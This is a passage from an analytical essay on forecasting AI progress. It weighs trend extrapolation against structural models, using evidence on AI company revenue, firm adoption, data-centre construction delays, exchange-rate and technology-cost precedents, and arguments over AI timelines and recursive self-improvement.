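The eventual outcome will dominate the calculation. Suppose his forecast stays at 26% until the end of 2028 and then moves straight to 0% or 100%. If AI research hasn't been automated, his total movement will be about 0.09, less than half of the 0.188 he started with, and he will seem to have updated too little. If it has, the total will be 0.57, and he will seem to have updated far too much. An analyst would have to average the result over dozens of his forecasts, on questions whose outcomes have different causes, before concluding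 that he updates too little or too much.

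## Forecasts of revenue, adoption and data-centre construction

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted most of the 2025 benchmark scores fairly well but badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

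### Why the revenue forecast was too low

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year by December and Anthropic about $0.9 billion, so an up-to-date figure would have been about $6.4 billion. The table shows the revenue that different growth rates would have produced.

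| Starting figure | Growth during 2025 | Revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion | 3.4-fold (implied by the median forecast) | $16 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 2-fold | $12.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3-fold | $19.2 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 3.4-fold | $21.8 billion |
| $6.4 billion | 4.8-fold (actual) | $30.4 billion |

The result was 1.9 times the forecast. About half of the miss came from the outdated baseline (a factor of 1.36) and the rest from underestimating growth (a factor of 1.40).

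Many respondents who explained their answers said they were extending growth of two to three times a year. Even from the correct baseline, tripling gives $19.2 billion, which is 37% too low. The trend they cited seems to have been accurate at the time. If the rise from $4.7 billion to $6.4 billion took four months, revenue was growing about 2.5-fold a year.

The median forecast assumed slightly faster growth than the trend respondents cited, and revenue growth then sped up, so precedent neglect is a poor explanation for the error. Respondents' clearer mistake was to treat an August figure as a December one. Threefold annual growth over the 16 months from August would have given about $20 billion.

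Respondents could also have misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025. If revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, the year's total would have been about $15.4 billion. Someone who predicted the growth correctly but misread the question would have given almost exactly the median forecast. Epoch AI's analyst doubts that this happened often. Of the 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two to the full year, though the other 22 were too vague to tell. Lifland pointed out that the starting figure was annualised, so anyone who multiplied it by a growth rate would have got an annualised answer anyway.

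The same respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share rose from about 0.4% to only about 0.6%. Some respondents with the highest forecasts assumed that job losses and worries about AI safety would attract far more attention. The analyst suspects that many people picked a small round number, so the error may not reflect a considered view.

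### The argument that institutions slow adoption

A company's revenue can grow quickly while most of the economy changes little. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a structural argument for expecting this. It distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, getting people to use them, and spreading that use through the economy. Better AI does little to speed up the later stages, because they depend on how fast people learn new skills, firms reorganise their work, and regulators and courts settle who is responsible for mistakes.

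Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took about 40 years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, and to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous, such as in hospitals.

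They also warn against measuring adoption by how many people have tried AI. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. If the share keeps rising by six percentage points a year, half of all firms will use AI by early 2031. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve, which rises faster towards the middle, it will reach half in late 2029.

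Comparing either date with the slower spread of electrification is unfair, because a firm counts as an AI user if one employee asks a chatbot to draft a letter, while Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about firms that rebuild their operations around the technology. The Census series could therefore rise quickly without contradicting them. A slow rise wouldn't show why firms were holding back. Reorganising might be difficult, or AI might not yet be useful enough for their work. If usefulness is the obstacle, a better model could speed up adoption considerably. Data on the share of working hours or completed tasks that involve AI would test the argument better, especially data from hospitals and other high-risk workplaces.

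### How revenue can grow faster than adoption

Revenue from firms is the number of paying firms multiplied by average spending per firm. The Census rate implies that the number of firms using AI grew about 1.35-fold a year. If revenue grew 4.8-fold over the same period and all of it came from these firms, average spending per firm would have grown about 3.5-fold. This is only an illustration, because the two growth rates cover periods that overlap only slightly, and the laboratories also sell to consumers and foreign companies.

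A few heavy users can produce most of that growth. Suppose 18 of 100 firms use AI and spend $10,000 each, or $180,000 in total. Later, 22 firms use it. Twenty spend $10,000 each, but the other two have given AI agents to all their programmers and spend $300,000 each. Adoption has risen by four percentage points, while total spending has more than quadrupled to $800,000.

The Census figure also gives a shop with five employees the same weight as a bank with 50,000. Most firms are small, so the share can stay low even if AI has spread through most of the largest companies, which spend the most.

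Forecasters therefore need a separate precedent for each quantity. Epoch AI's analyst quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI has become more impressive as fast as optimists expected, but more useful only as fast as sceptics expected. The analyst thinks revenue may be a counterexample, since customers paid far more than even this optimistic group had forecast. Patel and the analyst can both be right if AI became much more useful to a few customers and only slightly more useful to everyone else.

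### Why project schedules tend to slip

Companies that need more computing power announce data centres years in advance, so forecasters can use their schedules. Kahneman and Tversky's planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, is a reason for caution. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross measured it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students to predict when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took about 55, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. Their average prediction for how long the work would take if everything went as badly as possible was still only 49 days.

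When other students thought aloud while making predictions, they mostly described their plans and rarely mentioned how long earlier work had taken. Asking students to remember past assignments was not enough to correct their predictions, which improved when they also had to explain how that experience applied to the current task. By contrast, people overestimated how long someone else would take. Developers may therefore predict completion dates that are too early, and outsiders may predict dates that are too late.

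Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. The forecaster collects similar finished projects, works out how far each one missed its original estimate, and uses the distribution of those misses to adjust the new estimate. His paper *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006) reports average cost overruns of 45% for rail projects, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

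The first official use of reference class forecasting was for a tram line in Edinburgh. Planners had estimated that the line would cost about £255 million, or £320 million with contingencies. Based on past rail projects, they needed to add 40% to the basic estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, bringing the total to £357 million. For an 80% chance, they needed to add 57%, bringing it to £400 million. The same method works for completion dates.

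Choosing the right reference class for a data centre is difficult. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report average cost overruns of 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear power. They attribute much of the difference to modular design, since a solar farm consists of many identical parts. A data centre has rows of identical computers, which suggests it should run closer to schedule than most large projects. But it also needs a very large power supply, which can involve pipelines, substations and permits.

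### Colossus and its reference class

xAI set the best-known record in the industry when it built Colossus, its first large data centre, in Memphis in 122 days in 2024. BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes xAI's website as saying that the company "was told" to expect 24 months, and Elon Musk has described suppliers' quotes as 18 to 24 months.

Those quotes were close to what a good reference class would have given. *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, used records of US data-centre projects since 2003.

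| Outcome | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned during planning | 33% | 30% |
| Average time from plan to start of construction | 11 months | 15 months |
| Average time from start to completion | 9 months | 20 months |
| Fastest tenth, start to completion | 3 months or less | 10 months or less |
| Slowest tenth, start to completion | 17 months or more | 35 months or more |

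Colossus took four months, well under half the cutoff for the fastest tenth of large projects. Adding it to the 48 completed buildings behind the figures for large projects would lower their average time by only about ten days.

The 122-day record for Colossus also belongs in a different class from projects built on empty land, because xAI put the data centre in a former Electrolux factory. When Epoch AI estimates opening dates from satellite images, it assumes that fitting out a building takes 150 days after the roof is finished, so 122 days is quick but not extraordinary. The record also covers only the first phase. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 and 200,000 the following February.

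The project's power supply was also unusual. A large site can wait years for a grid connection, but xAI relied heavily on on-site gas turbines and batteries. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* describes the project as the first major one to do this and says many other companies have since tried something similar.

xAI repeated the approach in 2025 for its second site, Colossus 2. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, report that the company bought a warehouse on 7 March and had installed about 200 megawatts (MW) of cooling by 22 August. They say Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to do the same. Installed cooling isn't the same as working computers, however. Epoch AI's data show none in operation on 8 September and the equivalent of about 280,000 H100s on 19 October.

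A second fast build by the same company suggests that its method, not just luck, produced the first record, but other companies may find that method hard to copy. After objections to turbines in Memphis, xAI bought a disused power plant just across the border in Mississippi, where regulators let it run turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. It also rented about 400 MW of turbines from a supplier whose whole fleet was 600 MW, which left at most about 200 MW for competitors.

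The developer DataOne tried to match this speed in New Jersey. In March 2025 it planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a site for the cloud company Nebius in four months, using prefabricated parts. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) estimates that delivery took 10 or 11 months. The shell went up very quickly, but equipment arrived late and the cooling and electrical systems took much longer to install. Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider this very fast for the industry, so DataOne was faster than its reference class even though it missed its schedule by six months or more.

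### Dates for the first gigawatt data centres

Larger sites give a better test because Epoch AI published dates for them in advance. In November 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power. The range mixed observations with plans, because several sites were still months away from that level. The lower end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, so a forecaster who quoted it as a precedent would have been relying on a planned schedule.

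The table compares Epoch AI's projected dates for five sites with its later estimates. The later estimates cover only the power for computing hardware. Epoch AI says total power, which includes cooling, is 20% to 50% higher, so the table allows for that range.

| Site | Projected date for 1 GW | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | January 2026 | 1 GW by 23 March 2026 |
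| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1 GW between 6 April and 15 June 2026 |
| Microsoft Fayetteville | March 2026 (borderline) | 0.8 to 0.95 GW at the end of November 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 to 1 GW at the end of November 2026 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | About 1 GW or more on 1 November 2026 |

Every data-centre site was finished later than Epoch AI had projected, although its projections drew on satellite images and permits as well as company statements. At the three sites that reached 1 GW, the remaining work took roughly 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as projected.

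Some of these results are less certain than they look. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its power estimates about an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Fayetteville and Prometheus could each be above or below 1 GW. Epoch AI also removed five older buildings and a temporary structure from Prometheus's total in April 2026, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Abilene's November result, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), has the exact date Epoch AI had projected months earlier. The updates are automatic, so the entry may record the projection rather than a new observation.

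Company announcements were even less reliable. On 18 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was already a gigawatt cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April (Komersant, *Musk's company is the first in the world*). Epoch AI (2026) put its computing hardware at 239 MW five days earlier, and at 830 MW or more by mid-June. Colossus 2 therefore took 13 to 15 months from the purchase of the warehouse to reach a gigawatt of total power. xAI's original projection of 12 months was much more accurate than Musk's January claim.

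Delays at individual sites had less effect on the size of the largest data centre, because when one site is delayed, another can take the lead. Epoch AI found that the size of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, with New Carlisle and Prometheus alternating as the largest in the first half of 2026. Extending that trend to the end of November 2026 gives the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, and Colossus 2 had about 1.5 million. The trend was fitted to data up to the middle of 2026, so this comparison tests it over only about six months.

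### Disagreement over delays in 2026

Reports of widespread delays appeared in early 2026. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) describes a forecast from the research firm Sightline Climate that 30% to 50% of 140 projects due that year would be late. *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that used satellite analysis by the data company SynMax and found that major projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months.

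One example was a ten-building campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. In early April, the images showed six cleared plots and signs of construction on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, but considered 2027 more realistic. It also reported slow progress at another OpenAI site in Milam County.

OpenAI said its construction programme was on schedule, Oracle said every data centre it was developing for OpenAI was on time, and SB Energy said the same about Milam County. These claims are hard to check because the companies may be working to private schedules that differ from the announced dates. Satellite images can show that a campus isn't close to finished, but not whether it is behind a private schedule. Epoch AI's tracking supports SynMax on Shackelford, since it projected no working computers there until January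 2027.

Records for Abilene also suggest that some OpenAI sites were late. Building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026) reports that they were still not online in June. In April, an Oracle post had implied that only 200 MW was running, so Epoch AI moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November.

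Knuhtsen and colleagues accept that such delays happen but reject the claim that half of 2026 capacity was late or cancelled. They argue that other trackers count speculative projects, announced by developers with no customers, financing or equipment, that were never likely to open that year. Their forecast for data centres that the largest technology companies build for themselves had changed by only about 1% in six months, and their forecast for space that developers rent out had changed by less than 5%. They have a commercial reason to defend this forecast because their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells it in competition with a product from SynMax.

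Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of reference class. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) examined 138 projects due in 2025 and found that the typical building time had fallen by five months. It also found that nearly 600 projects, totalling more than 30 GW, had been announced for 2026, but only about 200, totalling about 10 GW, were still likely to open that year. So developers who start building are finishing sooner than before, but most projects announced for a given year don't open that year.

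Even an established company can have trouble powering a site. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver a campus in New Mexico in the first half of 2027. The site needed a new gas pipeline, but the state had refused permission to cross its land and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route. Using the inside view, Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their date for first power to 2029, later than the developer's date.

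### Allowing for projects that nobody builds

The 33% abandonment rate that Brandsaas and colleagues found covers projects that never start, while the 40% of sites with possible delays may open a few months late. A forecaster who adds up announced capacity needs to allow for both. If companies announce ten large projects of equal size, about seven will go ahead, opening on average about 35 months after they enter planning.

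The total is much less predictable when one project is very large. If ten projects of equal size each have an independent 30% chance of being abandoned, the share of the total that goes ahead has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If one of the ten makes up half the total, the standard deviation rises to about 24 points. Brandsaas and colleagues found this effect when they simulated US spending on data centres. Their average forecast for the second quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of $370 billion, but the middle 90% of simulations ranged from $240 billion to $450 billion, largely depending on whether a few giant projects went ahead.

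The abandonment rate may not apply to the current boom. Data-centre plans from 2019 to 2022 averaged $114 million in value, compared with nearly $2 billion in 2025. Brandsaas and colleagues had to leave most recent plans out of their estimate because nobody yet knows what will happen to them. The rate has also varied between years, from about 20% to 45%, and they suggest it could rise if companies begin to expect less profit from AI. In their simulations, raising it from 33% to 45% lowers average investment by about 18%.

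The method works best about a year ahead, when most of the spending comes from projects that companies have already announced. By the end of 2027, the forecast depends mainly on future plans. If new plans fall to a quarter of their recent pace, forecast spending is about $360 billion a year, and if they double, it is about $930 billion. Forecasters can't tell which of these will happen from even a detailed record of past projects.

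### The panel's forecast of 92 gigawatts

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel how much capacity the world's hyperscale data centres (those of at least 100 MW) would have by the end of 2030. The median expert forecast 92 GW, the median superforecaster 86 GW and the median member of the public 83 GW. All three forecasts fall within the International Energy Agency's projection of 62 to 108 GW for 2030, up from its estimate of 36 GW for 2024.

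The expert forecast implies growth of about 17% a year, or an average of just over 9 GW of new capacity annually. That looks low given construction since then. SynMax estimates that the United States alone added about 11 GW of data centres in 2025 and was likely to add about 10 GW in 2026. Adding both to the IEA's figure gives 57 GW at the end of 2026, without counting new capacity in other countries. The world would then need to add less than 9 GW a year to reach 92 GW by 2030, which is slower than the recent American pace.

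This comparison is rough because SynMax's total may include sites too small for the IEA's definition, and the two may measure capacity differently. The panellists also answered before SynMax published these figures. Even so, their median makes sense only if they expected construction worldwide to slow, or if they gave the surge in new plans little weight. Some did expect a slowdown, since they described the boom as a bubble. Others may have considered shortages of power and equipment, or the long lead times that some forecasters expect to slow the growth of computing power.

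The panel's forecast falls inside the IEA's range, but this is only weak support for it. The panel's question took its definition and 2024 baseline from the IEA, so panellists may have started from the same evidence. The range is also wide, from 10% to 20% growth a year.

### When deployment was slower than forecast

Forecasters can expect too much from new infrastructure. In the same institute's 2022 tournament, both groups were too optimistic on two climate questions about technologies that companies had to build at scale.

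| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters (median) | Domain experts (median) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

The carbon-capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60. Plants worldwide were already capturing roughly 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. The hydrogen forecasts were closer, but too low: the actual cost was 1.7 times the superforecasters' median and 2.1 times the experts'.

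Reliance on announced projects could explain much of the forecasters' error on carbon capture. During the tournament, Occidental Petroleum was planning a plant in Texas that would capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year and open in late 2024. It didn't open on time. A forecaster who expected it to, and counted its full capacity, would have given a number close to the experts' median. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives the forecasts without the reasoning behind them, so it doesn't show whether forecasters relied on this plant or any other.

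Announcements were a poor guide to how much green hydrogen capacity would open on time. *The Green Hydrogen Ambition and Implementation Gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2025) tracked 190 projects and found that developers had completed only 7% of the capacity announced for 2023 on schedule. Many of those projects had no committed buyers, because green hydrogen cost far more than hydrogen made from natural gas. The largest AI data centres usually have a customer before construction starts, so green hydrogen is probably too pessimistic a reference class for them. It is a closer match for speculative sites with an announced opening date but no customer.

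## When precedents deserve more weight, and when less

To decide whether green hydrogen is a fair precedent for AI data centres, forecasters have to judge transfer variance (T), the part of the weighting rule that allows for differences between past and future cases. The rule also uses the error in measuring the past rate (P) and the rival model's error (M). Forecasters can't measure any of these exactly for AI, but they can check seven conditions that raise or lower them.

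### Seven conditions to check

| Condition that favours the precedent | Variance it changes | AI forecast that illustrates it |
|---|---|---|
| The record and the forecast concern the same quantity, measured the same way | Lowers T | LEAP asked about 80% time horizons, but METR's headline doubling times describe 50% horizons |
| The record contains several independent cases | Lowers P | DataOne planned a four-month build, a speed that only xAI had shown, and took 10 or 11 months |
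| The forecast period is short compared with the record | Lowers P and T | Cotra extended Epoch AI's capabilities index by a year, and in September the index was within a point of her trend |
| The causes of the past trend still operate | Lowers T | The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes a large share of computing |
| The quantity is far from any ceiling | Lowers T | Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, which started at 72%, were too high |
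| Nobody picked the cases because they were records | Lowers P | After o3's jump on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's analyst expected a score above 50% for 2025, and the result was 41% |
| The rival model's key parameters are poorly measured | Raises M | Cotra's Bio Anchors took its rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper on image classifiers |

Some of these conditions matter more than others. In the earlier worked example, the precedent got a weight of 0.51. Tripling the number of independent cases would raise that to 0.59, and halving the standard deviation of the transfer error would raise it to 0.65. Doubling the standard deviation of the model's error would raise it to 0.81. Forecasters deciding how much to trust a trend should therefore carefully check the accuracy of the model they would otherwise use.

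Ceilings and records also bias the precedent in a known direction, so forecasters should correct the precedent's estimate before weighting it. For a percentage score, one way to do this is to extend the trend in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 100%. On that scale, the actual rise on SWE-bench Verified from 72% to 81% is about as large as a rise from 50% to 63%. The correction is incomplete if faulty questions put the real maximum below 100%.

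A series of records is a fair precedent when the forecast is also about a record. The history of record-setting AI data centres is the right starting point for predicting the next one, but a poor guide to how fast an ordinary developer builds.

### Exchange rates

Economists have compared structural models with naive baselines for much longer than AI forecasters have. In the best-known comparison, *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (Meese and Rogoff, 1983) tested three leading exchange rate models. These explained a currency's value by differences between countries in money supply, income, interest rates and expected inflation, and one also included trade balances.

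Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. They fitted each model to the data up to November 1976 and forecast the dollar's value one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Then they added a month of data, refitted the models and forecast again. They measured the dollar against the pound, the mark, the yen and a weighted basket of currencies.

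The models needed future values of their inputs, such as next year's money supply, and Meese and Rogoff used the actual values. Even with this advantage, which real forecasters don't have, none of the models beat a *random walk*, meaning a forecast that the rate will stay where it is. The models had fitted past data reasonably well, but that did not ensure good forecasts.

Supplying the true inputs removed one source of model error, so the rest must have come from the equations or their estimated coefficients. A companion study, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), tested the coefficients by replacing the estimates with values from economic theory. The conclusion was the same, which suggests that small samples were not the whole problem. Similarly, an AI forecaster who knew exactly how fast training computation would grow until 2035 could still be far off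 about what that computation would achieve.

Meese and Rogoff also tried six statistical methods for extending a series, including one that gave recent data more weight, as well as a random walk that kept drifting at its past average rate. None of these generally beat a forecast of "no change" either, so the result supports using the current level as a precedent but does not show that people should extrapolate trends.

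That difference exists because traders who spot a predictable trend in a currency can profit by betting on it, which tends to remove the trend. Nothing similar stops a benchmark score from rising predictably. The result also has exceptions. *Was It Real?* (1985), a follow-up with a better test, found that the models did "somewhat less badly", and later research found that world commodity prices help explain the exchange rates of Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

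### Technology costs

The cost of a technology is a closer analogy for AI progress, because it often changes in one direction for decades. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) forecast the costs of 53 technologies using only the data available at the time of each forecast, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

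yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is that year's random shock. Unlike a trend line, this method assumes shocks last. If a technology is unusually cheap this year, the forecast starts from the new price and does not return to the old line. Farmer and Lafond found this more accurate on average than fitting a line, especially over short periods.

The equation also shows how quickly errors should grow. Suppose a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, and each shock has variance K². A forecast τ years ahead then has an error variance of

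K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from τ years of new shocks. The second comes from the error in the estimate of μ, which has variance K²/m and is repeated in every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast period is as long as the record. Beyond that, the error in μ contributes more.

METR's series began in 2019, so it covers six or seven years. With six yearly changes and shocks of 0.5 doublings (an invented figure), the standard deviation of the forecast is 0.54 doublings after one year, 1.1 after three, 1.7 after six and 3.0 (a factor of eight) after twelve. These figures understate the uncertainty, because the equation assumes that μ never changes.

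Several technologies in the sample had structural breaks, and the measured errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond concluded that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting from the trend useless.

Cost trends also differ greatly between technologies. Solar modules cost $256 per watt in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall of about 2,330-fold after adjusting for inflation. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive. Extrapolation would have predicted the right direction for all three, while experts underestimated US nuclear costs by about a factor of three for several decades.

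Structural modellers made the opposite mistake about solar power and other renewables. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy-economy models had underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their costs. They based their own forecasts on statistical methods that researchers had tested on more than 50 technologies. Because the modellers repeatedly erred in the same direction despite a public record of falling costs, they seem to have neglected precedents, though they may also have expected governments to withdraw their support.

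The evidence from technology costs supports giving AI trends substantial weight, but less than solar trends deserve. A dollar per watt, adjusted for inflation, means nearly the same thing in 1980 and 2013, whereas METR has had to replace its tasks as they became too easy for AI. Farmer and Lafond could also estimate typical forecast errors from 53 technologies, but AI has no comparable set of completed cases.

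### The case for structure

Under *Wright's law*, an older rule that ties costs to experience, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by a fixed percentage. If production grows at a steady rate, this gives the same forecast as a steady trend over time. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier comparison in which the two approaches roughly tied for first place.

Time trends and Wright's law give different forecasts when production speeds up or slows down. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two for solar modules and explains that a time trend gives an unconditional forecast, while a forecast from Wright's law depends on how much people produce. A government that wants to know how much cheaper solar would get if it doubled its purchases needs the forecast from Wright's law.

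In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued more generally that statistical relationships depend partly on how people behave under current policies, so a new policy can change those relationships (the *Lucas critique*). For example, past data might suggest that higher inflation reduces unemployment. If a government keeps inflation high for this reason, workers and firms come to expect it, and the benefit can disappear.

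As a precedent, the growth of AI training has a similar weakness. It reflects what companies chose to do while investors were willing to fund them and governments let them build. To predict what would happen under a limit on training, a forecaster has to model how companies would respond. The critique also applies to structural models if their equations only summarise past behaviour.

David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, and Michael Clements traced many of the worst failures in economic forecasting to sudden shifts in a quantity's long-run average. Suppose growth has averaged 2 doublings a year and jumps permanently to 4, and that in a structural model, half of any departure from the old average disappears within a year. From the year after the jump, the model will predict 3 every year and be wrong by 1 each time. A forecaster who predicts the same growth as last year will be wrong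 by 2 in the year of the jump and right after that.

Hendry's work therefore supports using structural models mainly before a break, when knowing the causes may give a warning that past data can't. Once a break has happened, the latest observations may be more useful than a model that nobody has re-estimated.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, show what such a warning could look like for AI. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on effective compute, and that developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need computing power. OpenAI's research computing and the time horizon both grew at steady rates in the past. Together these imply that

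future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues applied this relationship to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, systems with a 50% horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and those with an 80% horizon of one month would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued.

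A test of part of the theory used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. A single relationship between computation and time horizon explained about 91% of the variation within families, but horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The forecast dates also depend on OpenAI's projected spending, and OpenAI could spend more or less than it projected. The theory also assumes that additional research labour can't speed up algorithmic progress, which rules out the feedback that many forecasters expect once AI systems do research.

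### Whether lead times will slow computing growth

OpenAI's projection is one reason to expect slower growth in computing power. Epoch AI gives another in an essay on lead times, the delays between planning an AI model and releasing it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about six months. Building a data centre takes one to two years, or two to three if it is very large and has its own power plant. A new chip factory takes four to five years.

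These delays matter because investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather expand in steps of perhaps tenfold and see what each step earns before funding the next. The larger the step, the longer they wait for that information. Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase would add about a year to the wait, which would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster at OpenAI from about 2030 to 2035.

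The size of the effect is unclear. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, so reaching $1 trillion would take 1.8 tenfold increases. At one year per increase, the delay would be less than two years. A five-year delay implies more than two years per increase, but another passage in the essay gives eight months as the central estimate and four months as plausible.

The slowdown has not appeared yet. When Epoch AI wrote the essay, OpenAI's spending on computing was growing 2.2-fold a year, and by November 2026 the rate had risen to threefold. Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but has since projected that it will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028. These figures don't refute the argument, which concerns larger investments than companies have made so far. Epoch AI also expected laboratories to keep expanding training runs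 fivefold a year for another year or two by devoting more of their computing power to training.

### Erdil's case for slower timelines

Some forecasters doubt that extrapolation supports early dates, even if growth continues. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) centers on which trend to extend. No benchmark measures whether AI can do every remote job. The share of US income that goes to workers is a direct measure of automation, but extending its trend would put full automation a century or more away.

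Erdil prefers Nvidia's revenue, because it covers most buyers of AI chips and the company reports it every quarter. Erdil then estimates how much revenue would correspond to full automation of remote work. In the US, wages make up about 60% of output, and jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of wages, or $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which Erdil lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its past exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.

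He expects growth to slow well before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. In his preferred projection, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the seventh 8.5, so all seven take about 26 years. AI 2027 assumes the opposite, with each doubling taking less time than the last, but both forecasts' dates are sensitive to the assumed shape of the growth curve. If the $20 trillion threshold were off by a factor of two, his date would move by about a year under steady growth, but by eight years or more under slowing growth.

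Erdil's median of about 20 years also relies on a structural estimate. He calculates that by then, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains, assuming each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. He puts the chance of fully automating remote work within ten years at 30%.

Erdil's choice of a slow-moving economic measure is reasonable, because benchmarks have often risen faster than AI's usefulness at work. But the dotcom boom is a single case that people remember because it ended badly, so it has the same weakness as a record build time. Leading AI developers' revenue grew 4.8-fold during 2025, faster than the year before. A forecaster using his method should now expect the slowdown to start later, though one year can't settle a forecast for the 2040s.

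### Whether AI research will speed itself up

Erdil sees only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months without much more computing power. Others think AI's help with research will push progress above the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* said substantial automation of AI research was likely once time horizons reached tens of hours, and METR's latest measurement was already at least 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing code themselves to having agents write and edit entire files.

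The question is whether this help is strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one that continues without growth in staff, training computation or other outside inputs. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and that research produces better algorithms. The loop accelerates by itself if

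return to research × gain in research per index point × index points per gain in algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have tripled each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute increases by a factor of 2.7 (*e*). The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

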